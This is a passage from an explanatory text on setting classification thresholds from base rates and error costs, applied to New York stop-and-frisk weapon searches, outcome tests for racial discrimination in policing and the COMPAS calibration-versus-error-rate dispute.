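| 0.1% | 3 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 6.2% |
| 3% | 2 | 0.44 | 35% | 94% | 8.1% |

With a separation of 2, raising the base rate from 0.1% to 3% moves the cut-off from 2.16 to 0.44. The errors are as harmful as before, but many more people now have a risk of at least 1%. If an installer copied the 2.16 setting from the first site to the second, the detector would flag only people with a risk above 24%, as if a miss were about three times as bad as a false alarm instead of 99 times.

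As separation increases, the cut-off first falls and then rises. At a separation of 1, only an extreme signal can raise a person's risk from 0.1% to 1%. At 2, a smaller signal is enough. Beyond about 2.15, the cut-off rises again because the positives' curve moves further to the right and the cut-off moves with it.

Engineers in speaker recognition set the cut-off on the likelihood ratio instead. In *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021), a system that minimizes expected cost accepts a match when the likelihood ratio exceeds C_FA(1 − φ) / (C_miss φ), where φ is the base rate and C_FA and C_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 0.1%, the signal must be about ten times as likely for a positive as for a negative. At a base rate of 3%, the required ratio falls to about a third,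 so some signals that are more likely for a negative than for a positive would still justify a flag.

### Costs, capacity, hit rate and recall

Many organizations never estimate the two costs. They review as many cases as staff can handle, or set a target for the hit rate or recall. Each of these policies still sets a threshold on the probability scale, and the cost rule then gives the ratio of costs that would justify that threshold. The table lists these ratios for 100,000 people, 100 of them positive, with a separation of 2.

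| Policy | Threshold t | People flagged | Positives found | Hit rate | False alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm | 1% | 1,600 | 44 | 2.7% | 99 |
| Review the top 1% | 1.4% | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 68 |
| Hit rate of at least 10% | 4.9% | 167 | 17 | 10% | 20 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 0.057% | 23,700 | 90 | 0.38% | 1,750 |
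| Software default | 50% | 1 | 0.7 | 63% | 1 |

A capacity rule requires only a ranking. To review the top 1%, a team sorts people by signal and stops at 1,000, which puts the cutoff at a signal of 2.34 in this population. The risk at that cutoff is −6.91 + 2 × 2.34 − 2 = −4.23 in log-odds, or 1.4%. The team doesn't need to know this figure, and miscalibrated scores would select the same 1,000 people if they preserved the ranking.

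The drawback is that the threshold changes whenever the population changes. If positives became ten times rarer, the team would still review 1,000 people, but the lowest-risk person reviewed would have a risk of only 0.14%. The team would be acting as though a miss were as bad as 700 false alarms instead of 68, although nobody had decided that misses had become more serious.

Flores and colleagues separate independent decisions from decisions that compete for a fixed number of places. Intensive-care admissions compete, for example, because giving one patient a bed takes it from someone else. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much a limit of, say, three beds reduces the benefit of a model that recommends admissions. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, though a false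 positive in a converted bed carries a higher penalty.

Review capacity works better as a maximum than as a target. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, 1,600 people are worth reviewing, and a team that can review only 1,000 should choose those at highest risk. But if a miss is only 20 times as bad, about 170 people are worth reviewing, and filling the other 830 places would do more harm than good.

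A minimum hit rate limits the proportion of flags that are wrong, which can make it attractive to an agency that has to defend its searches in public. When positives are rare, however, it lowers recall. A hit rate of 10% leaves 83 of the 100 positives unflagged, and a hit rate of 50% would leave more than 98. Setting a minimum recall instead leads to more wrong flags. To find 90 of the 100 positives, the screen must flag nearly a quarter of the population, including people whose risk is below the base rate.

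Recall is also the hardest of these quantities to verify, because its denominator includes the positives nobody flagged. An agency can count how many of its searches found a weapon, but not how many weapons it missed, because only searches produce labels. If its scores are calibrated, it can estimate recall by dividing the sum of the scores above t by the sum of all scores. That estimate depends on the calibration of very low scores, where known outcomes are often scarcest.

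### The last person flagged and the average person flagged

Reviewing the top 1% gives a hit rate of 3.7%, but the person at the threshold has a risk of only 1.4%. The hit rate is the average risk of everyone reviewed, and it is higher than the marginal risk of 1.4% because some people are far above the threshold.

The decision to flag more people or fewer should be based on the marginal risk. If the first 1,000 reviews find 37 positives, the next 1,000 would find only about 11, because the risks in the second thousand range from 1.4% down to 0.8%.

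Confusing the hit rate with the threshold also misstates how the policy weighs misses against false alarms. If the 3.7% hit rate were the threshold, a miss would count as much as 26 false alarms, but under the actual policy it counts as much as 68. With a target hit rate of 10%, the agency would flag 167 people, including some with risks as low as 4.9%, and find 17 positives. If it flagged only people with a risk of at least 10%, it would flag 48, find 9 positives and have a hit rate of 18%. So where the law requires a certain level of suspicion for every search, a hit rate at that level does not show that each search met it.

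How far the hit rate exceeds the threshold depends on the risk distribution. At a threshold of 1% and a base rate of 0.1%, the hit rate is 1.4% when the class separation is 1 and 6.2% when it is 3. Two groups subject to the same threshold can therefore have different hit rates, which complicates detecting a double standard from hit rates alone.

### Why a threshold of 0.5 flags almost nobody

Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. Elkan notes that the resulting two-class classifiers implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who doesn't choose a threshold will often get 0.5. By the cost rule, that threshold is right only if a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss.

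As calculated earlier, when the base rate is 0.1% and the separation is 2, very few positives have evidence strong enough to raise their risk to 50%. Among a million people, the default threshold of 50% would flag about 11, including seven of the 1,000 positives.

The 0.5 threshold gives the highest possible accuracy. Flagging nobody produces 1,000 errors per million people, all of them misses, and the 0.5 threshold produces 997. Reviewing the top 1% produces more than 10,000, because it adds 9,600 false alarms relative to the 0.5 threshold and removes only 367 misses. That is much worse if every error counts the same, but better if a missed weapon is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary search.

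Accuracy is nevertheless the usual measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At both the general machine learning conference and the one on fairness and accountability, more than half the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy. Papers at the third conference, on health, favoured AUC, which involves no threshold.

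One common remedy is to change the training data so that 0.5 becomes the right cut-off. Elkan proves that to make a threshold of 0.5 act like a threshold of t, the developer should multiply the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 1%, this means keeping one negative in 99. The scores are then much too high to be read as probabilities for the real population. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold t to the resulting probabilities, provided they are accurate.

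### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method that medical statisticians introduced in 2006, puts hits and false alarms on one scale. Its measure is

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of people screened. The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FA/C_miss, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of misses. Net benefit is therefore the cost that the screen saves compared with flagging nobody, in units of one miss per person screened.

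Flagging the top 1% in the example finds 37 positives per 100,000 people and raises 963 false alarms. If the threshold of 1.4% reflects the true harms of the two errors, each false alarm is 1/68 as bad as a miss, so the false alarms together are as bad as 14 misses. The net benefit is therefore 37 − 14 = 23 per 100,000, equivalent to finding 23 positives with no false alarms.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in terms of the hit rate:

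net benefit = share flagged × (hit rate − t) / (1 − t)

A screen is thus better than flagging nobody exactly when the share of positives among the people it flags exceeds the threshold t. It is better than flagging everyone exactly when the share of positives among the people it does not flag is below t. Calibrated scores always pass the first test if they flag anyone, because everyone flagged has a risk of at least t. Miscalibrated scores can fail a test if the people they put on the wrong side of the threshold outweigh the rest.

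Suppose an agency buys a model built where 1% of people were positive and uses it unaltered where only 0.1% are. The model's estimated odds are then about ten times too high for everyone. With a threshold of 1.4% stated risk, the agency flags 11,900 people per 100,000 and finds 79 positives. The hit rate is 0.67%, less than half the threshold, and the net benefit is −93 per 100,000. Flagging nobody would be better, although the model's AUC is still 0.92. If the estimated odds were ten times too low instead, the agency would flag about 30 people and the net benefit would be 6, which is better than flagging nobody but worse than the 23 available from calibrated scores.

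Underestimation does more damage when the threshold is below the base rate and the normal practice is to act on everyone. Vickers and colleagues mention a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk. Using it had a lower net benefit than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy, which is what doctors would have done without the model.

Calibration matters most at the threshold. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that if a score ranks people correctly, the order-preserving rescaling with the highest net benefit is one that is calibrated at the threshold. A score of 40% where the true risk is 60% could do no harm if the threshold is 1.4%, since those people are above it either way. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, but add that a developer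 often doesn't know the future base rate. The scores then have to be calibrated over the whole range where the threshold might fall.

Poor calibration can affect models' net benefits more than it affects comparisons between the models. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, miscalibration in particular groups of patients reduced each model's net benefit but had little effect on the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways.

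### Can anyone price a missed weapon?

The cost rule requires a ratio that many people would refuse to state. A missed gun may lead to a killing or to nothing, and a wrongful search may take thirty seconds or leave a lasting distrust of the police. The person searched also bears a burden for the benefit of others, which some people would regard as a question of rights rather than total harm.

A threshold implies a judgment about how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, whether or not anyone states it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In 2013, two American heart associations recommended statins for people with a ten-year risk above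 7.5%. Mishra and colleagues calculate that this threshold treats the benefit to a person who would otherwise have had a heart attack or stroke as about 12 times the harm to a person who would not. In a weapons search, a threshold of 1% means that among 100 people just above it, one has a weapon and 99 are searched unnecessarily, and officials can debate whether that is acceptable without mentioning money.

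An agency cannot avoid the trade-off by declining to discuss it, but it does not follow that every search with a favourable ratio is permissible. Someone who believes that police must never search a person on a 1% suspicion can treat that as a lower limit on the threshold t and apply the cost rule only above it.

Even when errors have known dollar costs, those costs may fall on someone other than the person being screened. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) report in *Algorithmic Insurance* that malpractice payments for undiagnosed breast cancer average nearly $1 million per litigated case, while a false positive on a mammogram costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. If every missed cancer led to such a payment, the threshold would be 0.12%. If only one in a hundred did, it would be 11%. Both thresholds are based on the provider's liability, and neither accounts for the harm a missed cancer does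 to the patient.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also question whether firms should minimize average cost. A firm that one enormous claim could ruin may care more about its average loss in the worst scenarios, known as conditional value at risk. In their mammography case study, thresholds that maximize accuracy raise this figure by 77% in screening and by 297% in diagnostic use, compared with thresholds chosen to minimize it. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise limit the cost rule to risk-neutral decision makers, and warn that it can fail when the value of acting on one person depends on what happens to others. Deterrence is an example in weapons searches, because a search can affect people who only hear about it.

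An agency can test a proposed threshold t by asking what ratio of costs would make it correct and whether anyone would defend that ratio. Break-even analysis applies similar reasoning to the decision whether to screen at all. After a federal appeals court ordered the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take public comments on its airport body scanners, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected that TSA's proposal contained no estimate of the benefits. It accepted that the benefits were hard to calculate, but complained that TSA had not even done a break-even analysis, which calculates how many attacks the scanners would have to prevent to justify their cost. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), included a break-even table and put total costs for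 2008 to 2017 at $2.1 billion. At that cost, the scanners would break even if they prevented one $2.1 billion attack in the ten years.

An agency that can't agree on one ratio can examine a range. Vickers and colleagues do this for a hypothetical prostate cancer model with an AUC of 0.79, used on men of whom 10% have high-grade cancer. They consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before a biopsy. The model has a higher net benefit than giving everyone or no one a biopsy at every threshold from about 3% to 20%. A doctor therefore has reason to use it if they think a missed cancer is between four and about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

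They warn against using the same curve to pick the threshold, which has to come from a judgment about harms. In the 100,000-person example, suppose officials agree only that a missed weapon is between 50 and 500 times as bad as a wrongful search. Those two ratios give thresholds of 2% and 0.2%, and calibrated scores have a positive net benefit at both. But officials would search about 660 people to find 31 weapons at the higher threshold, and about 9,000 people to find 74 at the lower one.

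## Police stops for weapons in New York

New York City police recorded 2.9 million street stops between 2008 and 2012, enough to test the equal-variance normal model on real searches for weapons. Under stop-and-frisk, officers stopped pedestrians they suspected of a crime, patted down the outer clothing of some, and then filled out a form about the stop. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) used these forms to estimate the probability, just before each stop, that it would turn up a weapon.

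The analysis includes only the 760,502 stops in which officers gave the suspected crime as criminal possession of a weapon. Success is easy to define for these stops because the officer either found a weapon or didn't. In 2011 and 2012, officers found a weapon in 3% of them, usually a knife.

That 3% is the base rate among people an officer had already picked out as suspicious. The share of all pedestrians carrying an illegal weapon is presumably much lower, and Goel and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to people no officer would have stopped.

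### A probability for each stop

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which adds up contributions on the log-odds scale, to 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010. The inputs were facts that an officer could have known immediately before the stop:

- the person's sex, race, build, age, height and weight
- the date, the time, and whether the stop was indoors, in public housing or on public transport
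- whether the officer was in uniform, was answering a radio call, and had watched the person for long
- the reasons ticked on the form, such as "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements"
- the precinct and the local hit rate

The local hit rate is the share of the previous year's weapon stops that found a weapon, with nearby stops counting most. A stop d kilometres away has a weight of exp(−d²/2), so a stop two kilometres away counts about a seventh as much as one at the same location. The regression also included every pairwise combination of inputs, which brought the number of variables to 7,705.

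Goel and colleagues then scored 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012 that had not been used to fit the model. The AUC was 0.83. To check calibration, they grouped the stops by predicted probability, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and compared each group's prediction with its actual hit rate. The two were close over the whole range, and also within precincts and within groups defined by age, race and sex. A random forest had the same AUC and gave similar results.

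Of the stops in the test years, 43% had less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon and 19% had less than a 0.5% chance. The calibration check is coarse at this end of the scale because rounding puts a 0.6% stop and a 1.4% stop in the same group. The study's ranking of stops by likelihood of finding a weapon provides a second check. The top 58% of stops contained 90% of the weapons, so the bottom 42% contained the other 10%. Since the overall hit rate was 3%, the hit rate in the bottom 42% was about 0.7%, which agrees with scores below 1%.

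In stops for all suspected crimes, officers frisked only 56% of people. The scores are therefore probabilities that officers would find a weapon, which may be somewhat lower than the probabilities that the person had one.

### Testing the two-number model

An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a separation of 1.35. The table compares the study's other results with the equal-variance normal model's predictions at that separation and a base rate of 3%. The last column shows what happens if the stops come from two kinds of place.

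| | Observed | Normal model, φ = 3%, δ = 1.35 | Two kinds of place, δ = 1 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Stops below 1% | 43% | 43% | 42% |
| Stops below 0.5% | 19% | 24% | 19% |
| Weapons in the top 10% of stops | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Weapons in the top 50% of stops | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Stops needed to find half the weapons | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Stops needed to find 90% of the weapons | 58% | 49% | 51% |

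With only two inputs, the model predicts almost exactly the share of stops with less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon. It is less accurate in the tails. Weapons were more concentrated in the highest-risk stops than the model predicts, and the top 6% of stops found weapons about 25% of the time. The lowest-risk 42% also found weapons more often than predicted, at 0.7% rather than 0.46%.

Much of the misfit probably comes from pooling stops from different places. Average hit rates ranged from under 1% in some public housing to over 30% for stops on public transport in certain precincts. One pair of normal curves cannot describe such a mixture well, even if a separate pair fits each place.

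The last column of the table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of stops happen in places where the hit rate is 25%, and the other 95% in places where it is 1.8%, which keeps the overall rate at 3%. Within each kind of place, the signals are normally distributed with a separation of only 1. The mixture matches the observed share of stops below 0.5% and comes close to the observed concentration of weapons at the top. The study doesn't establish that there were exactly two kinds of place, but pooling places with different hit rates can produce a tail of the right size.

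It also changes what the AUC means. Within each invented place the AUC is 0.76, but it rises to 0.84 in the pooled data because high-risk places supply many of the weapons. Part of the real regression's 0.83 may therefore reflect where the stop happened rather than how well officers could distinguish two people on the same street. When Goel and colleagues left the precinct and the type of location out of the regression, it needed considerably more stops to find the same number of weapons, which supports this interpretation.

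Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found a related pattern in the same stops in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing machine learning under changed conditions. They trained a classifier without precincts and set one citywide cut-off to find 60% of the weapons. Among stops above the cut-off, the hit rate was 7.5% in the Bronx and 22% in Manhattan. Training on Bronx stops alone did not help, and they suggest that weapons are inherently harder to predict for some groups of stops. A difference in base rates could also produce this gap. If the signals separated people equally well in both boroughs, Manhattan's prior odds would have to be 3.6 times those of the Bronx, which is well within the range of local hit rates.

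Pooling explains less of the misfit at the bottom. The two-place mixture still puts 90% of the weapons in the top 51% of stops, but the actual figure was 58%. Perhaps some people with weapons gave no sign that the form could record. The way officers filled in the forms may also have contributed. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that officers followed "scripts of suspicion" when justifying stops, and ticking the same boxes for everyone would make people with and without weapons look alike on paper.

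### Guns alone

Officers found guns in only 12% of the successful weapon stops of 2008–2012, so the base rate for guns in the test years was about 0.36%, or one gun for every 280 weapon stops. When Goel and colleagues retrained the regression to predict guns, 95% of the stops had a predicted chance of finding a gun below 1%.

In the two-number model, the base rate accounts for nearly all of this change. Lowering φ from 3% to 0.36% while keeping the separation at 1.35 raises the predicted share of stops with a risk below 1% from 43% to 92%.

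The separation was somewhat lower for guns than for all weapons. The top 12% of stops contained half the guns, twice the share of stops needed to find half of all weapons. That implies a separation of about 1.2 and an AUC of 0.80, and raises the predicted share of stops with a risk below 1% to 93%. With this separation, the model correctly predicts that the top 10% of stops contained 46% of the guns, but it predicts 88% for the top half, where the actual figure was 83%.

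The choice of target therefore matters as much as the choice of threshold. A rule against stops with less than a 1% chance of success would have prevented 43% of these stops if finding any weapon counted as success, and 95% if only finding a gun did. Anyone who justifies the stops by the danger of guns has to do so using the probability of finding a gun.

### A later model of more stops

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, estimated weapon risk for a wider set of stops, about 1.1 million made in 2011 and 2012 for any suspected crime. They trained decision trees on some of the roughly 800,000 stops from 2008–2010 in which officers had frisked the person. The AUC was 0.79 on other stops in which officers frisked the person. The 99th percentile of estimated risk was about 9%, and the scores were reasonably well calibrated below that level, although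 somewhat too high for white people.

*Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, by Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, used a similar model, which estimated an average risk of 2% for stops in those years and a risk below 0.5% for more than 15% of them. With a base rate of 2% and an AUC of 0.79, the equal-variance normal model predicts that 25% of stops have a risk below 0.5% and that the 99th percentile is 14%. Both predictions are too extreme. One possible reason is that the AUC comes only from stops in which officers frisked someone, while the risk distribution also includes people they did not frisk.

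A 99th percentile of 9% seems low compared with the earlier study. The top 6% of weapon stops, about 17,300, had a hit rate of 25%, and they would make up 1.6% of the 1.1 million stops. If only 1% of all stops exceed 9%, either risk climbs very steeply within that last percentile or the later model missed some of the risk that the first regression captured. In both cases, a smooth normal tail describes the riskiest 1% of stops poorly, and the later model's calibration is also least certain there.

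### Reasonable suspicion as a probability

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop a person on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime. The officer must be able to state facts that would make a reasonable person suspect a crime. Reasonable suspicion requires more than a hunch but less than probable cause, the standard for a full search. To frisk the person, the officer must also reasonably suspect that they are armed and dangerous. Courts have not said how probable the crime or the danger must be.

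Under one reading, the relative standard, suspicion is reasonable if the person is more likely to have a weapon than a member of the general public. Goel and colleagues note that a 1% chance may be ten or more times the rate in the general public, because New York has strict gun laws, but they still find this standard too tolerant. A calculation supports them. The standard requires only a likelihood ratio above 1, which a quarter of innocent pedestrians would have at a separation of 1.35, however rare weapons were.

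The alternative is an absolute threshold. If stops must have at least a 1% chance of finding a weapon, 43% of the weapon stops fail. At 5%, 84% fail under the single normal model and 89% under the two-place mixture. Among stops for suspected drug offences, 12% had less than a 1% chance of finding drugs and 56% had less than a 5% chance. A single threshold for all crimes would therefore affect weapon stops far more than drug stops. If a missed weapon does more harm than a missed bag of marijuana, the cost rule would justify a lower threshold for weapons. But the legal test is about suspicion, and it is unclear how much weight a court would give to harm.

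The average hit rate of 3% cannot justify stops below the threshold, and in several public housing complexes even the average was below 1%. Lawsuits also revealed training materials that told officers to question people in public housing without reasonable suspicion of trespassing. Precincts may require different amounts of evidence for a stop, but none may require less than the legal minimum.

In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the main court case about the policy, analysts judged stops by the reasons officers ticked on the form. "Furtive movements" alone did not justify a stop, but "furtive movements" with "high crime area" did. The analysts classed 5% of all stops as unreasonable, and the judge thought the true figure was considerably higher.

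The regression results suggest why counting reasons can be so lenient. Goel and colleagues fitted a smaller version using only the precinct, the type of location and 18 of the ticked reasons, none of which could lower the estimated chance of a weapon. Only five reasons had any weight. A "suspicious object" multiplied the odds of finding a weapon by about 13, and the other four mattered much less. "Furtive movements" and "high crime area" added nothing once the regression included the precinct and type of location, yet ticking those two could make a stop reasonable on paper.

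Officers could apply a simplified version of the regression in their heads. They would give 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sights and sounds of criminal activity and 1 for a suspicious bulge, then stop the person only if the total reached a number set for the area. Officers using this rule would find half the weapons with 8% of the stops, compared with 6% using the full regression. The required total would tend to be higher in high-crime areas, because so many of the stops there had found nothing.

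Goel and colleagues also found hit rates of 2.5% for Black people, 3.6% for Hispanic people and 11% for white people. Differences between places explain only part of this gap.

### What officers saw and the form did not record

Officers may have noticed things that the form has no box for, such as the way someone walked or a remark from a shopkeeper. Goel and colleagues accept that, if so, they may have overestimated the number of stops with little chance of success. They reply that the regression included hundreds of details, and that the police department designed the form to capture what it considered important. They also argue that, because officers must be able to state the grounds for a stop, it is hard to defend one by appealing to grounds that nobody could write down.

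Calibration limits the objection further. In the 42% of stops with the lowest risk scores, officers found weapons about 0.7% of the time, whatever they had seen. Extra information could show which of these stops were more likely to find a weapon, but it could not change the average. Therefore, at most about 70% of them could have had a true chance of 1% or more, and only if those stops all had a chance of exactly 1% and the rest had none.

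Extra information is more likely to raise than lower the share of stops with little chance of finding a weapon. In the equal-variance normal model, increasing the class separation from 1.35 to 2 while holding the hit rate at 3% raises the share of stops with less than a 1% chance from 43% to 65%. Better evidence would mostly show that people were innocent, since officers found no weapon on 97% of those they stopped. An officer who had such evidence and still made the stop would have less justification than the form suggests.

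The objection is stronger for any single stop. A score of 0.6% describes a group of stops with similar recorded details, and one officer in that group may have had an excellent reason for the stop. The scores can show that many stops lacked a good chance of finding a weapon without showing which ones.

The forms could also mislead in the opposite direction, because officers completed them after the stop. An officer who has just found a knife may be more likely to tick "suspicious object". That would inflate the AUC and make the best stops look more predictable than they were at the time. Supervisors reviewed the forms but could not easily detect this.

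Models trained only on frisks also have the selective labels problem. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that an officer may ask someone a few questions before deciding whether to frisk them, and the form does not record the answers. People who gave reassuring answers would then be less likely to have a weapon than others with the same recorded details, so the model would overestimate their risk.

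Defenders of the policy could also argue that it was meant to do more than find weapons, since frequent stops might deter people from carrying them. Goel and colleagues answer that the officers in these cases gave suspected possession of a weapon as their reason, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal. Deterrence also fits poorly with a standard that requires suspicion of the particular person stopped, because random stops could deter others just as well, and the Constitution generally forbids them.

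### Fewer stops, higher hit rates

Court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the policy led to a sharp reduction in stops from late 2013. In the last four months of that year, police made 3,985 weapon stops, down 88% from 33,683 in the same months of 2012. The hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. These figures imply that weapons found fell from about 1,000 to 440, a much smaller percentage drop than in stops.

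The threshold calculations predict a rise in the hit rate if officers give up their weakest stops first. Cutting stops at random would have left the rate at 3%. Goel and colleagues estimate that choosing the 3,985 stops their regression ranked highest would have raised it to 17%, so officers achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

Stops continued to fall, and in 2016 the city reported 12,404 for all suspected crimes, 98% fewer than at the peak in 2011. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that serious crime held steady. This is evidence against a large deterrent effect, although crime might have fallen further with more stops. At the peak, police made nearly 700,000 stops in a year and found about 800 guns, roughly one for every 900 stops.

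More recent data suggest that other cities have followed a similar path. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) uses records from 16 large American cities for 2019 to 2023. Pedestrian frisks fell from an average of 30 a day per million residents to 16, while the share that found a gun rose from 2.6% to 6.1%. The hit rate for contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, rose proportionally much less, from 27% to 32%. Abrams and Goonetilleke think this pattern fits the law, which permits a frisk only for weapons.

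They prefer the explanation that frisks had greater downsides for officers after the 2020 protests, so officers required stronger evidence before frisking someone. But gun ownership also grew during the pandemic, and a higher base rate would raise the hit rate even if officers kept the same threshold. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using hit rates alone.

New York is an exception because its gun hit rate rose from 5% to 9% of frisks while its frisks also increased, from 3.2 to 4.4 a day per million residents. A higher threshold for frisking cannot alone explain this, because it would have reduced the number of frisks. More people may have been carrying guns, or officers may have become better at recognizing those who did. Even so, no city in the study found a gun in more than a tenth of its pedestrian frisks.

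When pedestrian stops fall, police may still stop the same people in other ways. In Chicago, reported pedestrian stops fell from about 600,000 in 2015 to 100,000 in 2016 after a legal settlement. Traffic stops then grew from about 100,000 a year to nearly 600,000 by 2019, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suspect that police had partly replaced pedestrian stops with traffic stops.

Higher hit rates have not settled whether police stops in New York are constitutional. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) describes a federal monitor's review of 603 stops from 2025. The monitor found that specialized units, including teams the city created in 2022 to look for illegal guns, made unconstitutional stops, frisks and searches at higher rates than the rest of the department.

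The hit rates depend on officers recording frisks that find no gun. Lau (2026) reports in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* that police left almost 10,000 stops unreported in 2025. Abrams and Goonetilleke cite an earlier audit of body-camera footage, which estimated that the city undercounted its stops by about 40%. If officers had failed to record 40% of their frisks in 2023, and none of those had found a gun, the true hit rate would have been 5.4% instead of 9%.

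## Inferring the threshold behind police searches

In New York's weapon stops, officers found a weapon far more often when they stopped white people than when they stopped Black or Hispanic people. One possible explanation is that officers stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of reasoning, now called the outcome test, in 1957. Applied to policing, it implies that officers who hold everyone to one standard should find contraband equally often in every group. But two groups held to the same standard can have different hit rates if their risks are distributed differently.

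### One threshold, two hit rates

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine two easily distinguished types of white driver, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75% chance. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black drivers.

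The false positive rates differ too. Suppose a tenth of each group belongs to the riskier type, and officers search 100 of every 1,000 drivers in each group. Of the 100 white drivers searched, 25 are innocent, which is 2.7% of all innocent white drivers. Of the 100 Black drivers searched, 50 are innocent, which is 5.3% of all innocent Black drivers.

Economists call this problem inframarginality. A double standard concerns the people officers only just decide to search, but hit rates and false positive rates also depend on people far above that margin. In the example, nobody is near the margin. Officers who required a 60% chance of a hit for white drivers and only a 5% chance for Black drivers would search exactly the same people, so the outcome test cannot distinguish that double standard from equal treatment.

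Corbett-Davies and Goel use the equal-variance normal model to study how the two rates change when the threshold is fixed. The table shows results from the same model with a threshold of 10%.

| Base rate | False positive rate, AUC 0.76 | False positive rate, AUC 0.92 | Hit rate, AUC 0.76 | Hit rate, AUC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 11% | 8.5% | 17% | 31% |
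| 10% | 31% | 16% | 20% | 37% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% | 27% | 45% |

Both rates rise with the base rate, but the false positive rate rises much faster. At an AUC of 0.76, raising the base rate from 2% to 20% multiplies the false positive rate by 44, while the hit rate slightly less than doubles. Better separation raises the hit rate in every row and usually lowers the false positive rate. At a base rate of 2%, however, it raises the false positive rate, because weak evidence rarely lifts the risk of anyone in such a group, innocent or guilty, above 10%.

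### Calibration or equal error rates?

The best-known dispute over such differences concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. The tool's developers replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for either race.

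Both could be true, and with different base rates they almost have to be. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the hit rate equal the odds of the base rate times recall ÷ false positive rate. If two groups have the same hit rate and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. A theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2017 extends the conflict to scores with no threshold. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, calibrated scores cannot have the same average among positives in both groups and the same average among negatives. The earlier formulas for mean scores give a short proof. If both averages match across the groups, so does the gap g between them. The negatives' average is φ(1 − g), where φ is the base rate, so the base rates must match as well, unless prediction is perfect and g is 1.

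Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept unequal error rates. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, and the researchers' own risk scores had nearly the same AUC for both groups (0.76 and 0.75). With a detention threshold of 25% for everyone, the equal-variance normal model gives false positive rates of 23% for Black defendants and 8% for white defendants. To equalize these rates with the least loss, a court would have to detain white defendants above a 17% risk and Black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these thresholds, which would widen the gap and contradicts the explanation that follows.) Courts would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who pose a higher risk, and the victims of the resulting crimes would mostly live in the released defendants' own communities.

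Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that equal false positive rates can come from worse prediction. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into progressively larger groups and gave each defendant their group's average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, the Black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest.

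The first argument for equal error rates is that innocent people should not be searched more often because of what others in their group do. In the table above, at an AUC of 0.76, officers search 11% of innocent people in a group with a base rate of 5%, and 62% in a group with a base rate of 20%. Hardt and colleagues add that requiring equal rates gives developers a reason to collect better evidence about the group with more errors. Rearrest is also an imperfect label for reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, and a score calibrated to arrests would reproduce that difference.

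The argument for a single threshold is stronger for police searches than for bail. An officer who searches a car usually learns whether it contained contraband, so the outcome depends less on later decisions by other police. Different false positive rates between groups are then poor evidence that officers used different standards. They are still a good measure of which groups bear the burden of the searches, and a police force can reduce that burden for every group by raising the threshold for everyone.

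### The threshold test

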